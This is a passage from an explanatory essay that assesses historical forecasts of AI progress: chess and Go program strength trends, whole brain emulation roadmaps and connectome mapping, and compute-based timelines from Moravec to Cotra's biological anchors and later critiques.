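Hyatt, who wrote the former champion program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the poll and then changed his prediction to a later year. He had spent years on the problem of how a program should judge a passed pawn with no other pawns to support it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and his program often could not determine which. He was right about the weakness, but Deep Blue won even though no one had fully solved such problems.

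Coles's trend gave the right year, but he thought parallel hardware might bring the win forward to 1994, a worse forecast. Ray Kurzweil also did well, predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. AGIRecord's *kurzweil-1990* notes that he was less successful with his forecasts that speech recognition would replace keyboards and that telephones would translate conversations in the 1990s.

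### How much each ply was worth

The gain per ply is a route-specific measure, since it applies only to programs that search. Once search had been shown to work, however, the measure was very useful. It linked the speed engineers could buy to the playing strength they wanted, and they could check it by experiment, as Thompson did by playing versions of Belle against each other that differed only in depth. It also allowed a forecast for a machine that nobody had built, which a list of past ratings could not provide.

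Faster hardware seems to explain the rise in chess programs' ratings, but the match is partly luck. If six times the speed adds one ply of search depth, and speed doubles every two years, programs gain a ply every 2 × log₂ 6, or 5.2, years. At 200 points per ply, that is 39 points a year, almost exactly the observed slope. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, points out that if hardware explained the whole trend, better software would have contributed nothing, which is implausible. Hans Berliner, in a message that Hsu (1990) answered, reported that his machine Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 to 2413 in five years with no increase in hardware speed.

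Deep Thought's designers used the same rule to forecast their next machine. It would be at least a thousand times faster, which would let it search log 1000 / log 6, or 3.9, plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, that adds nearly 800 points, and they predicted a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's best.

Deep Blue was later and slower than planned. In 1997 it examined about 200 million positions a second, some 270 times as many as Deep Thought, and that speed increase should have added about 620 rating points. It scored 3½ out of 6 against a player rated around 2800, which corresponds to a rating of about 2860, roughly 260 points above Deep Thought's. This is a large shortfall, although six games give only a rough estimate and the two ratings come from different pools of players.

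Thompson's experiments had already shown that the gain was 200 points per ply only between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and smaller above that. Coles put the gain beyond master level at about 100 points per ply, which would have predicted an improvement of 310 points. The designers had the right route and a good measure of progress along it, but they extrapolated too far beyond the range where anyone had tested the measure.

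### Why experts expected search to fail at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 moves, and even perfect pruning leaves about 16 per ply (one player's turn). A thousandfold increase in computer speed therefore deepens the search by only 2.5 plies, compared with 3.9 in chess.

Scoring the positions at the end of a search was a bigger obstacle. Counting pieces can reveal a lot about a chess position, but all Go stones are alike, and whether a group of them survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves later. Searching a few plies deeper is of little use if the program can't evaluate the positions it reaches. Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, who edited the 1990 collection, expected Go to need a knowledge-based approach. Thompson hoped that Go would teach AI researchers what chess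 had not.

Two months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His reason, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after learning the game for a few months.

Results from handicap games suggested a much earlier date. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and each rank is worth about one stone. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts results into these ranks and treats a top professional as 9 dan. At the end of 1997 the best program, HandTalk, won two of three games with an 11-stone handicap against young players of about 6 dan. This implies a strength of about 6 kyu,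 14 ranks below a top professional. Grace finds that programs gained a bit under one stone a year in such games during the 1990s. At 0.9 stones a year, they would have closed the gap in about 2013, three years before they did.

Some evidence supported Hut's argument. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave the commercial version of HandTalk 20 stones and won, after studying its weaknesses over many games. However, according to computer-go.info, a person who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more. If Gailly's result reflects HandTalk's real strength, the program was about 25 kyu and the forecast moves to the mid-2030s, still about sixty years earlier than Hut's.

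### Monte Carlo tree search

From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors improved Go programs only slightly. In August 2006 the Taipei Times (2006) reported that humans still played Go better than computers. That year Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, and others introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which removed the need to score unfinished positions. A program using this method plays thousands of partly random games from the current position to the end, where counting the territory is easy, and prefers moves that lead to more wins.

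It also has to decide which moves deserve more of these trial games. A common rule, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

w / n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of trial games that began with the move, w is how many of them the program won, N is the number of trials for all moves together, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 trials and another 4 of 8. With c at 0.5, their values are 0.71 and 0.88, so the program tries the second move next, despite its lower success rate.

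Computing power was useful again. Grace reports that each doubling added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, with smaller gains at the top. Search worked for Go once programmers found another way to judge positions, so the expectation that it could not work was too broad.

| Date | Result | Implied strength of program |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Zen beats a 4-dan professional with 6 stones | About 2 dan |
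| March 2012 | Zen beats a 9-dan professional with 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram beats a 9-dan professional with 4 stones; Crazy Stone loses to the same player with 3 | 5 to 6 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 with no handicap | Above 6 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 with no handicap | Above 9 dan |

Most of these results are single games, so the strengths are approximate. But the best programs clearly improved quickly until 2012, and in 2015 they still needed a four-stone handicap.

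### AlphaGo and the trend

In 2014, experts did not expect computers to win at Go soon. A Wired article from that May, which Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014) excerpts, called expert-level Go one of AI's "greatest unsolved riddles". Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the best, disliked making predictions but told the magazine that a win without a handicap might take ten years. Such a win came less than two years later.

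Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two neural networks. One learned from human games which moves a strong player would consider. The other estimated who was winning, a judgement that earlier programmers had been unable to write down. It learned to do this from games that the program played against itself.

Between November 2010 and March 2015, programs gained 3.7 ranks in 4.3 years, or about 0.85 a year. They were still 3.5 ranks short of a top professional, and at that rate they would have reached that level in spring 2019, three years later than they did. Grace's rate of about one stone a year gives autumn 2018. A forecaster who looked only at 2012 to 2015 would have seen no progress and could not have given a date. Someone who started from Zen's win in March 2012 and assumed one stone a year would have predicted autumn 2015, which is close, but the forecast would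 have looked wrong for most of the time in between.

These dates differ by a few years, and all those based on a long trend were more accurate than Coulom's. The trend was much worse at predicting how fast programs would improve. They gained at least 3.5 ranks in the year to March 2016, about four times the earlier rate.

Some of that came from hardware, but hardware was not the main cause. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, while programs in some earlier contests had run on laptops. Zen, however, needed a four-stone handicap to beat an 8-dan professional in February 2016. Later that year, with neural networks and only 44 processor cores and four graphics cards, it won one of three games against the 9-dan Cho Chikun with no handicap.

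A forecaster could see the effects of both changes of method in the handicap record without understanding the methods. Monte Carlo search brought renewed progress after 2006, and neural networks brought a jump in AlphaGo's first public results. The record could not be used to predict either change, because a new method has no results until somebody builds a program with it. DeepMind also kept the October 2015 match secret until January 2016, so outsiders had about six weeks' warning before the games against Lee.

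In December 2014, researchers including some at DeepMind reported a neural network that picked the same move as a human expert 55% of the time and, without any search, beat an older program in 97% of games. This gave anyone following the new route a little more evidence and a good reason to expect faster progress, but the researchers could not say how many handicap stones stronger a good program would become by combining the network with search.

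## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain into software, may give forecasters no results to measure until almost every step works, whereas chess and Go programs gave them results from the start. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of its behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might simulate the writer quite well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits. An emulation would have the writer's memory of the event.

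### From a preserved brain to a running model

The usual plan has five steps:

1. **Preserve.** Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. **Scan.** They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which destroys the brain.
3. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it signals to other neurons. People correct the errors. The finished wiring map is a *connectome*.
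4. **Model.** Researchers choose equations for the cells and set the numbers in them.
5. **Run.** A computer updates every cell many times a second and exchanges signals with a simulated body.

The fourth step is harder than it looks because wiring alone doesn't determine when a neuron fires. In one of the simplest models, called leaky integrate-and-fire, a neuron's voltage rises when other neurons signal to it and otherwise leaks away. At a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Suppose each signal adds 4 units, the voltage loses 10% every millisecond, and the threshold is 10. Three signals a millisecond apart raise the voltage to 4, then 7.6, then 10.8, so the neuron fires. If the leak were 30%, the same signals through the same wiring would raise it to only 8.8, and the neuron would not fire. An electron microscope shows which neurons connect, but it reveals little about the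 molecules that determine signal strength, leak rate and threshold, so researchers also need recordings from living brains.

Forecasters liked this route because it seemed to need no theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a project could succeed with a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, even if nobody understood how the whole brain thinks. The goal was well defined, and existing trends in scanning and computing seemed to lead to it. They wrote that AI, by contrast, had no "clear metric of how far we are from success".

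Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that researchers would need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect. Emulation would also require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which finer details stop mattering. For example, a programmer can copy what a computer does without modelling the electrons in its chips. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible.

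### The 2008 roadmap

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It lists eleven levels of detail, from functional modules down to quantum interactions, and estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at most of them. It then extrapolates hardware trends to estimate the earliest year when enough computing power would be available.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
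|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes as well | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop participants thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4, which delays the forecast date by 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the other trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that computers should allow a human emulation before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough.

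The hardware forecast was good, although the supercomputer dates are confusingly labeled. The roadmap presents both sets of dates as applying to a $1 million computer, but the supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million in 2008. By the roadmap's own price formula, a $1 million computer would reach level 4 in about 2026. As a forecast for the fastest machines, the level 4 date of 2019 was only three years early, since the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations a second in 2022.

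The roadmap was less successful at identifying what would hold emulation back. It named computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the most likely constraints. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so by the roadmap's estimates a supercomputer could have run a level 4 emulation of a mouse brain in 2008. But nobody had the data needed for such an emulation, and in 2025 the largest detailed wiring map of a mouse brain still covered only about 0.2% of the brain.

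### Markram and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, gave a much earlier date. At a TED conference in July 2009 he said that his team could build a human brain in ten years. His models tracked currents within each neuron, and the roadmap published a year earlier gave 2033 as the earliest date for a supercomputer that could run a whole human brain in such detail. Even a forecaster who accepted emulation as the route therefore had reason to doubt that Markram would succeed by 2019.

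The European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes in 2013. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in the project's first year Markram again promised a cellular simulation of the human brain within a decade. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter about the project's management and scientific direction, and in early 2015 its board replaced the three-person executive committee, which included Markram. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

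The Human Brain Project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of one part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, 0.006% of the number in a human brain. It had not simulated a human brain, and Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, complained that he saw only "bits of the brain". Its researchers had also begun a 356-patient trial of whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures.

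A panel of independent experts was much more positive. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* quotes their finding that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields of research, though EBRAINS is the project's successor and chose the quotations. The finding is compatible with the critics' main complaint, because the panel judged what the project did for neuroscience, and a project can do useful science while missing the target that won its funding.

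### What researchers had mapped and recorded by 2026

The fullest account of the field since 2008 comes from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
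| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, largely uncorrected | Small areas in patients |

Google and the Janelia research campus publicly presented the map of the male fly's neurons in September 2026. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports a total of 166,700 neurons, including those in the nerve cord.

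Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated. A summary of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, at which point mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion.

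For that projection to hold, the cost would have to fall a hundredfold in about five years, a sharp break from the trend. From the worm map of 1986 to 2025, the cost halved roughly every five years, and at that rate it would reach $1 in about 2060. There is some reason to expect faster progress, since the latest AI tracing methods make at most a tenth as many errors of certain important kinds.

The worm is the best test of whether a wiring map is enough to emulate a brain. Researchers finished its first connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work, and any modern laptop can run a model of 300 neurons. Yet nobody has built a faithful emulation. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, covers 136 neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl toward food.

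Experiments on living worms help explain the delay. One team activated neurons one by one and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different paths from the ones expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

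Mammal brains are also physically difficult to record. Researchers can scan a preserved brain for as long as they need, but they must record a living one without damaging it, and light does not travel far through tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that emulations of mammals will have to infer what many neurons do from their structure and molecules, a method that researchers have yet to develop and test on small animals. They conclude in their report's summary that experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, are the main barrier.

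### The fly that Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

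Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), supports a much weaker claim. It describes how the company joined existing models of a fly's brain and body. The brain model has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with wiring taken from a real fly. The program passes signals between the two models every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, it activates the matching taste neurons.

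A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used only a few of them, and its staff set by hand how strongly each one affected movements such as turning. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. What the simulated fly saw had little effect on what it did, and the model largely left out learning, hunger and hormones. Eon wrote that its results did not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

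Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues answered with what they called a digital sphinx. They connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the link between them with reinforcement learning, and the fly walked. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that other neuroscientists think even a random network might make the fly walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's own fly was "not a full blown copy". Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 report, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

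A simulated fly that walks is therefore poor evidence of emulation. The underlying brain model has better support because it correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming in real flies, but those are only two behaviours. Measuring results regardless of how they were produced can't settle whether the model is an emulation, since "emulation" describes how a model works. A stricter test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in living flies, and check whether their behaviour changes in the same way.

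The male fly's connectome prompted another round of videos in September 2026, including one of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how people had made them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

### Whether emulation or other AI would come first

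Markram was wrong about when emulation would arrive. It is a separate mistake to assume that human-level AI must wait for emulation, and to use progress in brain scanning to predict when that AI will arrive. A forecaster can make the first mistake without making the second. Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, listed the possibility that AI would overtake emulation among the reasons for comparing timelines.

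Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who took part in the 2007 workshop, made the best-known forecast that emulation would come first. He expected emulations within about a century, and before other AI could do most human jobs. He explored the idea in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of emulated workers.

Hanson had also considered other routes, and had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, with no sign of acceleration, which implies a total of 200 to 400 years. This estimate did not assume a particular route, and it was badly wrong. Emulation looked faster partly because Hanson extrapolated experts' impressions of slow progress in a straight line.

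By 2016, there were signs of faster progress. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, and errors in speech and image recognition had fallen sharply in a few years. These results could weaken Hanson's forecast, but they couldn't provide a better date because no index combined them into a measure of general ability.

Leading AI researchers were already sceptical of emulation. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. Among respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers did. The second group is small, and the question was about contributions, not which approach would arrive first. Still, the results show that a forecaster's view of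 the route depended heavily on which researchers they asked.

By 2026 there was little doubt that other kinds of advanced AI would come before whole brain emulation. Language models had settled famous open problems in mathematics, while nobody had emulated a worm. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for complete emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly, and probably a few decades for a human. Someone who had judged AI by advances in brain scanning would have missed almost all of its progress. This objection does not apply to using the brain's computing power as a yardstick for other AI, because that requires no scanning.

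### Whether emulation could still matter

Supporters now argue most strongly for emulation as a scientific tool. Researchers could run the same experiment thousands of times on a model brain, change one connection at a time, and test drugs before giving them to patients. Other kinds of model may provide some of these benefits sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new recordings. A model that learned to predict those recordings would be a simulation rather than an emulation unless it also reproduced the brain's internal causal processes, but it might still be useful to doctors.

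Some people also hope that emulated humans would be easier to trust than other AI, because their values would come from a person. One difficulty is the amount of hardware required. On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. One of the largest AI chips they consider holds 288 gigabytes, so a single emulated person would need roughly 3,500 to 10,000 such chips. The same chips could run many copies of a language model.

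Accuracy over time is a more serious problem. An emulation needs the right rules for how experience changes its connections, or it can't form lasting memories as the original person would. Slightly wrong rules might produce someone who seems familiar for an hour but has a different character after a year, in which case trusting the original person would be a weak reason to trust the copy.

AI could speed up emulation, since tracing neurons is largely a software problem. But laboratories would still have to slice and scan the tissue, and AI couldn't shorten experiments that track how synapses change over weeks. This kind of help also makes emulation more likely to come after powerful AI. Emulation might come first if governments stopped other AI development for many years and let brain research continue.

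The case for emulating a small animal does not depend on any of this. According to the summary of the 2025 report, emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, probably less than the Human Brain Project received. Success would show which biological details a model can safely leave out. The roadmap's dates differed by decades depending on which details were assumed to be necessary.

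## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Forecasters can use the brain's computing power to predict progress in AI even if nobody plans to copy a brain. If a computer needs about as much computation as a brain to match its intelligence, a forecaster can estimate when that much will be available. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a famous forecast of this kind in 1988. Ajeya Cotra made a far more detailed one in 2020, and people were still arguing about it in 2026.

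### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec began with the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He had worked on robot vision, so he could judge how many operations a computer would need to do the same job. He scaled that estimate up to the whole brain and got 10^13 operations per second. In his book *Mind Children*, he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around the same time.

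Computers became as powerful as Moravec had forecast, and on schedule. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, writes that Moravec "just about nailed this part" and gives the actual year as 2008. The date was probably earlier, since Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 operations a second in 2002 and Roadrunner reached 10^15 in 2008. But these computers did not bring human-level AI. In a 2010 contest to identify objects in photographs, the winning program had five guesses per picture and still missed the right answer 28% of the time. Anyone following such results would have known that computers were far from human vision, let alone human intelligence.

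An error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would not fully explain why his forecast was wrong. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold underestimate moves the date only from 2010 to 2020. The estimate was also for running a mind, not for teaching it. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a computer that exactly matched the estimate would have needed 32 years to repeat a human upbringing, even if somebody had known how to make it learn.

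Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recounts that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, about 10^16 operations per second, and predicted from Moore's law that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil said in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second by 2023. That was too optimistic, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from late 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary precision, 240 times fewer than he forecast. The card is faster at lower precision but still falls short of his figure.

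Kurzweil's date for human-level AI may still turn out to be right. If it does, that will be only partly because of his method, since computing prices fell more slowly than he predicted and AI companies made up for it by spending billions of dollars.

### How Cotra estimated the amount required

According to Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020) narrowed the question in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. She asked in which year a project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

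This corrected Moravec's omission, because Cotra estimated the cost of training. But there is no obvious biological equivalent of a training run. It could be one childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra used six candidates, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. Epoch AI published a summary of the report in 2022 with these figures:

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
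|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as the short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
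| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | More than any of the anchors suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into the numbers. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds performs 10^24 in total, but Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher. She chose a higher figure because she thought engineers' designs usually fall well short of nature's, and because a low one would have implied that training AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, had already taken enough computing power to train a transformative model.

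For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The neural network anchors have the most weight, 65% between them. They multiply three quantities:

training compute = computation per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

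A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. Cotra took the first quantity from the brain. The third comes from scaling laws, which indicate how many examples a network of a given size needs. The second is the effective horizon length, meaning how much data it takes to see whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets that feedback in about a second. A model that learns to plan research projects might have to wait months. (METR's time horizon is a different thing, since it measures the tasks that a finished model can do.)

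Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10^9 seconds and called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. In the table, each step from the short to the medium to the long horizon multiplies the requirement by roughly 300.

### When a project could afford it

The other half of the model is a forecast of how much computing a large project could buy and how well it could use it. Cotra assumed:

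- The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

These trends and the weighted anchors together gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

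Cotra accepted that AI might arrive by another route. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so Epoch AI calls the year it becomes affordable a "soft upper bound" on when AI will arrive by any route. Cotra thought her model overstated the chance that AI would arrive by an early date, because regulation or another bottleneck could intervene, and understated the chance that it would arrive by a late one, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

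In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave their own figures for some of the model's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that these forecasters expected transformative AI later than the model would have predicted from those figures, so they evidently did not accept the model's conclusion.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

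Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had worked hard on the wrong problem. He argued that the arrival date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed reliably, he thought, and the forecast is unreliable unless the other two are also known. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently.

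Yudkowsky also expected that forecasts based on the best method known today would usually overestimate the computation required, because researchers find better methods and rarely forget them. Around 2006, someone on the internet calculated that evolution took about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain and concluded that AI was a long way off. The calculation became irrelevant once researchers could train networks with less computation than imitating evolution would take. If AGI arrived in 2040, Yudkowsky wrote, it would be by "some route that you don't know how to take".

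Cotra's model allowed for improvement in algorithms. Yudkowsky tested her rate of improvement by applying it to the past, where it implied that the methods of 2006 could play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used. He found that absurd, and the history of Go supports him. If each doubling of computing power adds around 100 rating points, 16 times as much adds about 400, far fewer than the programs of 2006 needed to reach professional level.

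Yudkowsky's weakest argument was "Platt's Law", an old joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was 2050, which fitted the joke exactly, but a good method could have given the same date. Yudkowsky had also made a failed forecast himself. In 1999, he called 2020 the most realistic date for AI that could rapidly improve itself.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He did not think the comparison with earlier forecasts undermined the report much, and he described the model as a tool for informing timelines rather than a complete method for generating them. He had already conceded that the model is set up as if developers will build AI in one particular way, and that they almost certainly won't.

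Karnofsky's reply supports the upper bound better than the median. If brute force would be enough by about 2050, methods that need less computing power can only bring the date forward, and Yudkowsky's argument about knowledge supports this conclusion. But his argument also implies that 2050 was too late for a good median, and the median is what most people took from the report.

Other critics doubted that computing would become cheap enough. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* disputes Karnofsky's conclusion that even the highest computing requirements would probably become affordable this century. These objections matter for the evolution anchor but have mattered little so far, because AI improved faster than the model predicted.

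### How fast effective compute really grew

By 2026 Cotra's median looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) looks for the mistake. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared newer data from Epoch AI with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's later version of the model, written for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson's version added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, but it still assumed that AGI would come from scaling up existing methods.

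Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, overlooked the lengthening of training runs, and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates 200%, a threefold improvement.

Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but cannot yet do so for a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Alexander says that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

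His summary of the growth rates contains a slip. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, but 3.6 is Epoch AI's measured growth in physical computing power, before any gain from algorithms. Cotra's own assumptions give:

1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (price) × 1.30 (algorithms) = 2.4 times a year

The measured total is about 10.7 times a year, the product of two factors that round to 3.6 and 3.0. A simplified forecast shows the difference. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations. Suppose that a transformative model needs 10^35, close to the medium-horizon anchor. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of 10^12, which takes 12 / log₁₀ g years if it grows by a factor of g each year.

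| Growth rates used | Factor per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 2.4 | 32 | 2052 |
| The figure Alexander gives for Cotra | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured computing power, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's computing power, measured algorithms | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured rates for both | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The first row matches Cotra's actual median partly by luck, because her model had spending grow faster before 2025 and capped it later. But the table shows that algorithms accounted for only a little more than half of the error. Correcting them alone makes the date 16 years earlier, and correcting physical computing power alone makes it 14 years earlier.

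Spending has also grown faster than doubling every two years. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those figures cover all of the companies' computing, including answering customers' questions, so they are not directly comparable with Cotra's figure for a single training run.

When the goal is far away, errors in growth rates distort a forecast more than errors in the requirement. Choosing the long horizon instead of the medium one adds about six and a half years at Cotra's rate of growth, but less than two and a half at the measured rate.

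### One wrong number or an unsound method

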